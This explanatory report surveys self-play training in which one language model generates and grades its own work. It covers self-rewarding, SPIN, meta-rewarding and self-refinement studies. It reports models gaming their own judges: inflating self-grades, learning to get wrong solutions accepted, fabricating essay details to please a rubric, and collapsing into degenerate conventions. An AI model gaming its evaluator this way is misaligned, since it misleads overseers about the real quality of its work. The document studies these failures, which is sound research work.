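# When one language model is both generator and judge: co-adaptation in self-play training

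## Background: one model in two roles

In self-play training, a language model supplies part of its own training signal. Developers usually take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and improve it on tasks that people wrote, with grades from people or from a separate scoring model. In self-play, the model does some of that work itself. It may write an answer and then grade it, or invent a problem and then solve it. This is attractive because human labels are expensive, and few people can provide them for hard enough problems.

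The generator produces an output, and the judge scores or accepts it. When one role invents tasks and another attempts them, they are called the proposer and the solver. A score is useful because the judge might catch what the generator missed. When the same network is both generator and judge, scores can rise because the answers have improved, or only because the two roles have adapted to each other.

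### One network, two players

A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Researchers who train one with rewards call it a policy and write it as π_θ, where θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same weights produce different behaviour when the instructions at the top of the input change, so one model can act as both players with only two prompts. Both players are the same policy conditioned on a role, written π_θ(output | input, role).

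*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer, called the challenger, is π_θ(question | challenger prompt), and the solver is π_θ(answer | question). The challenger prompt is a page of ordinary English asking for an input that will stress-test another language agent. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, where the system prompt specifies which player the model is. Whenever the model improves as one player, it faces a stronger opponent when it plays the other. *SPELL* (2025) uses one model as questioner, responder and verifier.

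### One round of training

Suppose a model is learning arithmetic without an answer key. Given the prompt 17 × 24, the model acts as generator and samples four answers: 408, 398, 408 and 418. For each answer, the same model then receives a second prompt containing the question, the answer and a request to say whether the answer is right. It marks the answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. In this role the model is a reference-free judge, because it is not given a correct solution for comparison. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the answers marked 1 more probable, and the next round begins with the changed model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of this kind, called self-rewarding training, in which the judge gives marks out of five.

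Nothing in the loop checks 408 against the true product. An external anchor is a source of evidence, other than the model's own weights, that could make this check. Here it could be a calculator, and in other tasks it could be a program's execution, a proof checker, human labels or an independent model.

This report refers repeatedly to two rules for turning marks into updates. The first is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning on human preferences. Each training example holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before DPO training. The update is largest for pairs that the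 current model still ranks the wrong way round. In a self-judging loop, the judge's marks determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected, so 408 might be chosen over 398.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores several samples for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes samples above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If the judge accepts one answer out of four, that answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each. The group average replaces a second large network that an older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its reference model.

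DPO and GRPO both learn only from differences in the judge's scores for answers to the same prompt. If the judge passes all four answers, DPO has no preference pair and GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from a uniformly lenient judge. A judge does damage when it passes some kinds of wrong answer and fails others, because the model then learns which kinds pass.

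### Why a model's own marks can help

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors together is quick. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) applies this argument to language models, where no known method can efficiently find a model's most probable response to a prompt in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. If a model can recognise good answers that it only sometimes writes, its scores for its own answers contain information worth training on.

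*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model gains by checking its own answers. They sampled 128 answers per question, had the same model check each one, and compared the accuracy of the answers that survived with the accuracy of all of them. They call the difference the generation–verification gap. On two mathematics benchmarks, medium and large models gained when they reasoned through the check in writing, while the smallest models mostly gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gain stayed under one percentage point at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Even a task that is easy to check in principle can be too hard for a given model to check. Checking a four-by-four sudoku grid is much simpler than filling it, yet among the Qwen-2 models only the largest benefited, rising 17 points from a base of 9%. When Song and colleagues repeated the whole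 procedure on grade-school maths, the gap shrank to almost nothing in two or three rounds. These were 2024 models, and the size at which self-checking starts to help has probably changed since, but the dependence on the task seems more likely to last.

The trivia result needs to be read with care in light of later work. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models from four families invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. In every family, the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. Both findings can be true, because filtering helps only if the right answer is among the samples, and a model may recognise a name that it never writes. Davidson and colleagues also retrained the models on a changed version of a fact. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they could accept both the new answer and the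 old one.

### What the roles share

"The same model" can mean three different things, and each gives the roles a different way to fail together.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, start a challenger and a solver as copies of one base model and then update each separately. The copies begin with the same gaps in knowledge, but updating one does not change the other.

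The two roles are more closely tied when they share weights. Kuba and colleagues add the challenger's loss to the solver's and update a single set of parameters on the sum, so any change that improves the solver also changes the challenger, and may make it better or worse. Their full method also includes a judge that is less closely tied to the model being trained: a frozen copy of the starting model, which scores the quality of each exchange.

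A model's context is the text it can read while it works. Yuan and colleagues give their judge a fresh prompt with the scoring instructions, the user's request and the response, so the generator and judge share weights but little context. In an experiment from *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), the model answers and then grades itself as a second step of the same episode, which is closer to a shared context. A judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer may find errors in it, or may follow it to the same wrong conclusion.

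### Who gains from what

The two roles can have opposing rewards, a common reward, or a mix of both. Under a zero-sum reward, one role gains exactly what the other loses. In SPIRAL, for example, the winner of a game gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Under a common reward, both roles are rewarded for the same outcome, as when a writer and a marker each get a point every time the marker passes an answer. The full version of Language Self-Play mixes the two by rewarding the challenger when the solver does badly and rewarding both roles when their exchange is of good quality.

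Kuba and colleagues added the quality term after problems with the zero-sum version. In some runs play degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the solver began answering most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. Competition between the two players didn't prevent this. A zero-sum reward determines only how the players divide the score, so it can't correct errors in the score itself, such as this reward model's bias toward Python.

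Opposed rewards on shared weights also make training unstable. One role in a game may have an advantage over the other, and a single average reward over both would then credit the model for being assigned the better role. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each role in each game and reward only what exceeds it. Without this correction, their models stopped reasoning after about 200 steps and produced empty thinking traces.

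### When the score rises and quality falls

A judge is a proxy for something else, such as correctness or the opinion of a careful reader. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grading at the scale they needed would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. As they optimised against these judges, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose to a peak and then fell.

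In the simplest of their methods, the generator writes n answers and the judge selects the one it scores highest. The gain in true score then follows d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

Part of the reason is selection. If a judge's score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answer out of many tends to have both high quality and an error in its favor. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises in this model, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, which requires a different kind of error, for instance on outputs unlike anything in the judge's training data.

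With more training data for the judge, the generator can be optimized further before it starts getting worse, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K, which corresponds to d², is how far the generator may move from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted their tests, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. Both studies keep the judge fixed while the generator trains, whereas a judge that shares the generator's weights changes with it.

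### Four ways to fail

When the arithmetic model marks its own sums, it can go wrong in four ways. These look alike to an outside observer because the marks are too high in each.

A **shared blind spot** is a kind of error that the generator makes and the judge accepts for the same underlying reason. For example, a model omits the carry when adding and writes 47 + 38 = 75, then makes the same mistake as judge and accepts the answer. This can happen without any self-play training. The usual measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, but a high rate alone doesn't prove that the two roles erred for the same reason.

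**Judge exploitation** happens when the generator's outputs shift towards what a fixed judge wrongly accepts. For example, if the judge tends to pass any sum with neat working, the generator's wrong sums acquire neater working over successive rounds. Researchers can detect this by keeping the original judge and having it grade the new answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did so with a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The frozen judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, while the number of wrong answers hardly changed.

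**Judge drift** is a change in the judge's standards during training, caused by changes in its weights. For example, a judge that used to mark 47 + 38 = 75 wrong now marks it right. Researchers can test for drift by showing the old answers to the new judge, which is the reverse of Zhou's test. Drift can be a side effect of training the generator, or the reward can cause it directly, as in Africa and Ting's experiment. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on single-digit arithmetic, film-review sentiment and one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from the true result. The first condition encourages inflated grades, because a model that grades itself honestly gets an average reward equal to its accuracy, while one that always gives itself full marks gets 1.

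On summaries, the grades models gave themselves ended about 0.92 above measured performance when the grades set the reward and about 0.55 above it when they didn't. Performance was measured by word overlap with a reference summary, which gives even decent summaries low scores, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than either number. On arithmetic, where answers are clearly right or wrong, grades that didn't affect the reward showed almost no inflation. One model, Mistral-7B, inflated its arithmetic grades when they did affect the reward but still got 75% of the problems right, so grade inflation and real learning can happen together.

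A **degenerate convention** is a pattern of behaviour that earns reward within the pair of roles but has no value outside it. For example, the generator answers 0 to every sum, the marker passes every 0, and the reward is perfect. Something very close to this has happened where the "judge" is a majority vote among the model's own samples. In experiments with lettered answers, *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a state in which the model's most likely answer to every question was the same letter and accuracy was 0.12, about what blind guessing would give. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite earlier evidence that prolonged training on rewards taken from a model's own outputs, without true answers to check them against, can end in reward hacking and a collapse in performance. A convention can grow out of exploitation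 or drift. An outside check such as a calculator would expose the one in the example on the first sum, but more judging within the pair would not, because by then both roles treat 0 as the right answer.

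## Self-rewarding models and self-play fine-tuning

Two schemes from January 2024 shaped much of the later work on self-play training of language models. Both have a model write answers, pair a better answer with a worse one, train on the pairs, and repeat with the new model. In the self-rewarding scheme of Yuan and colleagues, the model itself judges which answer is better. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, which always ranks an answer from an existing dataset above one that the model wrote.

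### A model that marks its own answers

Yuan's group began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and a small amount of data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 top-ranked answers to train it as a generator, and on 1,630 examples of judging to train it as a judge. The Open Assistant rankings didn't include scores or reasons, so a version of the model fine-tuned on only the 3,200 answers wrote both. The group kept a judging example only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Human preferences therefore guide the judge's initial training, but later training adds no new ones.

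The judging prompt scores an answer by adding up points. An answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being perfectly tailored to the question and showing expert knowledge. No point depends explicitly on whether the answer is true. With this prompt, rankings by the model trained without judging examples matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, compared with only 26.6% with an older prompt that described the five levels as alternatives to choose from.

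In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, scored every answer three times and averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected answers for DPO, and prompts were discarded if those two scores were equal. M1, the model trained on the seed data, produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, which then produced 6,942 pairs for training M3. When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model tended to score answers 4 out of 5, and the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs.

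| Model | Trained on | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Seed data | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| M2 | M1's pairs | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | M2's pairs | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Both abilities improved in every round, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a kind of virtuous circle. But most of the improvement in judging came from the judging examples provided by people, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training then added three percentage points.

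The human rankings also covered only answers that people had written. During training the judge marks the model's own answers, and nobody checked those marks against human opinion. To evaluate the generator, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later models more often. Language models did the rest of the evaluation, apart from some standard tests with fixed answers. One of them, Claude 2, also compared successive checkpoints during training to decide when each round should stop. This gave the training loop some outside evidence but did not affect the judge's marks.

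The growing length of the answers is a reason for caution, because language models tend to give longer answers higher marks. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the scheme on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three rounds its win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers became almost twice as long. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for the advantage of long answers, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from length. These figures can't show whether the cause was judge exploitation, judge drift or both.

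The gains were also uneven. M3 did little better than M1 on requests involving mathematics or logic, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. This is roughly what one would expect from a judge that awards points for coverage and clarity.

### SPIN: learning to tell the dataset's answers from one's own

SPIN has no marking step. Each training example holds a prompt x, the dataset's answer y, and an answer y′ written by the model from the previous round, p_t. The new model p_θ starts as a copy of p_t and trains to minimise the average of

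ℓ( λ log [p_θ(y|x) / p_t(y|x)] − λ log [p_θ(y′|x) / p_t(y′|x)] ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

The first ratio measures how much more probable the dataset's answer has become since the last round. Its logarithm is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and positive once the new model gives that answer a higher probability than the old one did. The second ratio does the same for the old model's own answer. The function ℓ turns the difference between the two logarithms into a loss, which is log 2, or about 0.69, when the difference is zero and shrinks towards zero as the difference grows. The constant λ sets how much a given change in probability affects the loss. If λ is 1 and training doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′, the difference is log 4 and the loss drops to about 0.22. The loss function is the same as DPO's, with the dataset's answer always chosen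 and the model's own answer always rejected.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between a judge and a generator. The judge is a function f(x, y) that should score the dataset's answers above the old model's. The next generator should then score as highly as possible with this judge without moving too far from the old model. For a given judge, the best generator has probabilities proportional to p_t(y|x) · exp(f(x, y)/λ). Solving this for f gives

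f(x, y) = λ log [p_θ(y|x) / p_t(y|x)],

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when the judge compares two answers. Every judge of this form therefore corresponds to one generator, and training the judge produces the next generator directly. The model judges an answer without any judging prompt: its score is simply how much more probable the answer has become since the last round.

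### Where play stops

If the old model already produces answers with the same probabilities as the dataset, no judge can tell the two apart. Swapping y and y′ flips the sign of the difference z, so z and −z are then equally likely. Because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is at least ℓ(0), which is log 2. The existing weights already achieve that loss, so further training can't lower it. Conversely, if the model and the dataset differ, a better model exists for some λ. The theorem identifies where self-play stops, but doesn't prove that training gets there.

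For the logistic loss above, if a round of training finds the exact minimum, the new probabilities are proportional to p_t · (p_data / p_t)^(1/λ), where p_data is the dataset's distribution. With λ = 1, one such round would reach the dataset's distribution. With λ = 2, an answer that is four times as common in the dataset as in the model's output would double in probability before rescaling. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in every round but the last. At that value, the same answer would become about a million times more probable before rescaling, far past the target, so in practice the method must rely on training that stops well short of the exact minimum.

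SPIN's dataset makes the judge harder to exploit. In a self-rewarding loop, a habit that the judge overrates appears among the chosen answers, so training makes it more common. Under SPIN, the chosen answer in every pair comes from the dataset, and the model's own answer is always the rejected one. If the model starts to open every answer with flattery that the dataset lacks, the next round makes flattery less probable.

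However, the anchor only pulls the model towards the kind of answer in the dataset, and the loss doesn't measure whether the answer is true. In one published example, the question is how the economy of Horsham, an English town, has grown compared with its neighbours. In the dataset's answer, the assistant says it has no access to the latest figures and suggests where to look. After three rounds, the model opens with the same disclaimer but then cites a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC and gives growth rates of 2.3% and 2.8%.

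The same anchor also limits how far the model can improve, because SPIN rejects the model's answer even when it is better than the dataset's. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 prompts from a dataset on which it had already been fine-tuned. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 57.2, so SPIN could still improve the model with this data when ordinary fine-tuning could not. Their paper describes the target as human data, but the dataset, UltraChat, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the quality of those models' answers set the limit in this experiment.

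This ceiling matters more the closer the model starts to it. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN and self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B after the same initial fine-tuning. SPIN raised the length-controlled win rate from 8.7% to 8.9% at best, while self-rewarding raised it to 19.9%. GPT-4o graded the answers, so some of the difference may come from preferences it shares with the model's own judging, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Self-rewarding lets a model learn from its own answers when they are better than the dataset's, which SPIN does not allow.

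### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding trains the model only on answers, so any change in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The same model also acts as a meta-judge, comparing two written judgments of the same answer and picking the more accurate one.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the meta-judge compare its judgments in pairs, in both orders. They ranked the judgments with an Elo-style rating system and used the best and worst as a DPO pair to train the judge. To limit length, a separate rule chose the shortest answer among those with scores near the highest and rejected the longest among those with scores near the lowest.

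Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with a similar length rule reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. These gains are less likely than the original ones to come from longer answers, because answer length stayed about the same.

Meanwhile, the judge became more lenient. When the judge from each stage marked answers from the same untrained starting model, the average mark rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. The meta-judge seems to be the cause. When two judgments gave different marks, it initially picked the more generous one 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time, and training on its choices taught the judge to be generous. The meta-judge is the same network as the judge, so it has no independent standard for correcting this. It also increasingly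 favoured whichever judgment it read first. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds.

The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the rounds began, and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after successive rounds. By the end, the judge was about as accurate as at the start, at least on human-written answers, although the generator had improved considerably. A lenient judge can still rank answers correctly, and DPO uses only the ranking. But leniency becomes a problem if scores cluster so close to the maximum that good and better answers get the same score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists this saturation among its limitations.

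### Two judges in the same weights

After a round of DPO, a self-rewarding model contains two judges: the prompted judge, which writes out marks, and the probability ratio from SPIN, which any DPO-trained model has even if nobody uses it. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on Mistral-7B over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The judges disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, the prompted judge was right about half the time when it expressed a preference. Its marks may have been little more than noise, which would explain why this model gained almost nothing from self-rewarding.

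The remedy is to train the two judges to agree, use only the pairs on which they do agree, and penalise length. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while training with a separate reward model reached 15.9%. Agreement between judges in one network is weak evidence by itself, because they can make the same errors, and training them to agree could reinforce those errors. Here, both judges were more accurate on RewardBench when they agreed, so their agreement was somewhat informative. It is less clear how much the consistency training contributed. Leaving it out of the final round lowered the win rate by only 2.2 points, but earlier rounds had already used it.

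Wang and colleagues addressed a different weakness of self-rewarding models. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the chosen and rejected answers become hard to tell apart. Over four rounds, the quality gap between them, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. DPO depends on this gap, so its training signal weakens. They maintained the gap by drawing rejected answers from the original model when those scored worse, and chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained copy when those scored better. Their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding with about the same computation.

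The current model was still the judge in that method. The researchers also tried replacing it with outside judges. A 13-billion-parameter judge clearly improved the results, while a 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter model judging itself. Independence alone seems to have helped little there, and the benefit came from a better judge.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a slowly updated average of the generator's past weights as the judge. This averaged model answers each question several times, and its majority answer becomes the label that trains the generator. A sudden flaw in the generator's answers therefore takes a while to affect the labels.

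### A world small enough to enumerate

How fast a judge should change is hard to study in a real language model, because nobody can calculate the true quality of everything the model might write. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) built a toy setting where this is possible. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality hidden from the judge. The generator and the judge are two small neural networks, and the judge's initial scores partly match the true ones. With so few outputs, Sarr could calculate exactly how good the generator was, how varied its outputs were, and how well the judge's ranking matched the true one.

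In the baseline, the judge updates on the generator's outputs after every generator update. True quality rose sharply in the first round and then barely changed. By the third round, the generator was producing almost the same sequence every time. The judge's ranking drifted away from the true ranking, while the average score the judge gave the generator kept rising to the end.

| Condition | True quality at the end | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
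|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated a tenth as often | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Slower updates plus some true scores | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continuous correction with true scores | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Drift can't be the whole explanation, because freezing the judge prevented it but barely improved quality. A frozen judge still has its original errors, and the generator can settle on an output that the judge overrates. The slowly updated judge matched the true ranking slightly less well than the frozen one, yet led to much better outputs. Sarr's explanation is that slow updates give the generator time to explore before the two networks adapt to each other.

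The best practical result came from combining slow updates with occasional correction on a small sample of outputs with true scores. Sarr calls this a toy version of meta-rewarding, but the resemblance is loose because the correction uses external scores, whereas the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* relied only on the model's own weights.

The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. The baseline is an average of five runs, one of which got stuck at a poor solution and lowered the average. Sarr attributes the benefit of averaging several judges to avoiding such runs. The table also shows the other practical remedies at the best of several settings.

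In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge is a separate reward model that trains alongside a proposer and a solver. When the judge was frozen, the solver improved until it reached the judge's level, after which the rewards no longer separated good answers from bad ones. The solver kept improving when the judge kept training, but the published curves stop at each method's best checkpoint, so they wouldn't show a later collapse.

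*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows such a collapse. Its method bases the reward on an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution, and in this experiment the model evaluated itself. The researchers deliberately kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, because the generator had learned to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

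## An essay writer that grades its own drafts

A generator can exploit a judge even when no weights change. If a model keeps revising one piece of text in response to the judge's comments, the text moves towards whatever the judge rewards. Researchers call this self-refinement when the same model writes and judges. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that a few rounds of self-refinement were enough to make a model's scores diverge from human judgments. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the experiment shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it happens now.

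### Five rounds of revision

Pan's group started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The model received one prompt as author and another as judge. Both prompts contained the same rubric, and neither mentioned that the other party was a language model. In each round, the judge commented on the essay and graded it, and the author rewrote it in response. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, counting the original.

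The judge gave marks out of ten for style, depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation), then an overall mark. The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds. With 23 essays, these four combinations produced 92 trajectories per model.

An online judge, an offline judge and human readers marked every version. The online judge worked within the dialogue, and its marks and comments shaped the next draft. The offline judge was the same model with the same rubric, but it marked one essay at a time without the history, and its marks affected nothing. The human readers were 23 people with a background in the humanities who had first passed a trial on essays of known quality. Three of them marked each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same trajectory.

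The offline judge was given the same text as the human markers, so any gap between its grades and theirs would come from the model's general preferences. Because it had the same weights as the online judge, any gap between the two judges' grades must come from the dialogue.

### The marks and the essays part ways

With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar marks. The online marks then climbed and levelled off well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human marks throughout. With GPT-4, the online marks were also too high, but the human marks also rose in the later rounds.

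For GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. More history can't be the whole cause, because the gap was clear when both saw one round but not when only one of them saw three. However, each combination had only 23 essays, so there may still be a gap where the result wasn't significant.

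Human and online marks for GPT-3.5 kept rising together only on conventions, the item that covers grammar. On the other items, the human marks levelled off after one rewrite or later fell. This is probably because the rubric defines good grammar as an absence of errors. A model can remove errors and recognise that they are gone, and most readers will agree. The top band for depth requires "deepening insight or wonder", which is much easier to imitate.

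One of the published GPT-4 trajectories, an essay on happiness, illustrates the imitation. The judge suggested more personal examples, so the author made up a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer, and the judge gave the new draft 10 on every item. Over the next two drafts, the "grand tapestry of life" in the opening line became an "intricate dance" and then a "grand waltz", while the marks stayed at 9 or 10. The rubric's top band for detail mentions metaphoric language, so the author was following it in a way. However, an applicant could not honestly submit the result.

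In a GPT-3.5 trajectory, the writer lightly edited the opening and added two sentences stating the story's lesson, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. The next draft was identical, but the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7. Individual scores were evidently noisy, so only the averages can show a trend.

### Where the misreading comes from

Pan and colleagues suggest that the essay writer and the judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. Revision then pushes the essay towards something they both overrate, which would be a shared blind spot in this report's terms.

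The offline judge's scores are a problem for this explanation. If the misreading were a property of the weights alone, a judge with the same weights and rubric should overrate the final essays even without seeing the earlier drafts, and the offline judge didn't. The explanation could still hold if the misreading forms during the dialogue. A model's reading of a rubric depends on everything else in its context, so two copies that have read the same exchange may come to misread the rubric in the same way, while a fresh copy does not. This would fit the results from both the offline judge and the four combinations of history. The experiment doesn't test it directly, though it might have done so by showing the offline judge the history of an unrelated essay.

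Anchoring is a simpler possible explanation. The online judge sees its last mark and its own advice, then an essay that has taken the advice, so a higher mark seems natural. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a more direct test. A judge marks an answer with no background, with a note that the answer is a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier mark. The researchers draw the earlier mark at random, so it carries no information, and the paper concludes that such marks compromise the judge's independence. Anchoring probably contributed to the essay result, but it can't easily explain why the gap depended on what the author had seen.

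The result also doesn't fit neatly under judge exploitation, because the offline judge, in effect the original judge grading the new outputs, didn't overrate them. The grading standard seems to have shifted during the conversation. That resembles judge drift, except that no weights changed and a new conversation resets the standard. Pan and colleagues call it in-context reward hacking.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists this as one of three ways a system can exploit a judge's mistakes: changing the weights, selecting among outputs, and revising text. The best-of-n method of Gao and colleagues selects among outputs, and it also works without training the generator. Keeping the weights fixed is not a safeguard on its own, because which of the three does the most damage depends on where the judge's errors lie.

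Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a similar pattern in six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics. Self-refinement made the outputs more fluent but also increased the models' bias towards their own work. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. Most of their quality measures were automatic comparisons with reference answers, so Pan's human marks are better evidence on writing.

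### The same output in a different place

A cleaner test of context keeps the output fixed and changes only where the judge reads it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs and rated whether they were correct, and the software's own tests determined which fixes worked. When GPT-5 read a fix in a fresh context, its ratings separated working fixes from broken ones with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared as GPT-5's own earlier reply, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. Its ratings became more generous, mostly for broken fixes.

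The prompt layout wasn't enough to cause this, because another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated GPT-5's fixes in the same layouts and stayed at 0.99. In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4, more hidden reasoning gave no consistent improvement.

These results support shared context as a cause, though perhaps by a different route than in the essay experiment. GPT-5 had committed to the answer, while Pan's judge had committed to its advice, since it received the essays as a college student's work and its earlier turns contained only feedback and marks.

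A fresh context is easy to set up, but there is little evidence that it makes a reviewer much better. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, a fresh-session review scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The difference between the first two is not significant. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), discloses that many of the session records cannot be verified, so these numbers are weak evidence. In any case, a new session doesn't change the model's weights, so any errors that come from them remain, and some of those errors may fool judges built on other models too.

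### Do models prefer their own writing?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from someone else, can't explain the gap in the essay experiment. It is an obvious possible cause because each rewrite replaced human prose with the model's own, but the offline judge's scores for the same rewrites stayed close to the human marks.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave early evidence that a model acting as judge can favour its own answers. It reported that GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. The paper also explained that a controlled test is hard because it isn't easy to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

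Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, picking the better one and, separately, the one it had written. If two models agreed on how their summaries of an article compared, their confidence in their own summaries would add up to 1. The sums exceeded 1, so on at least some articles both models preferred their own summaries.

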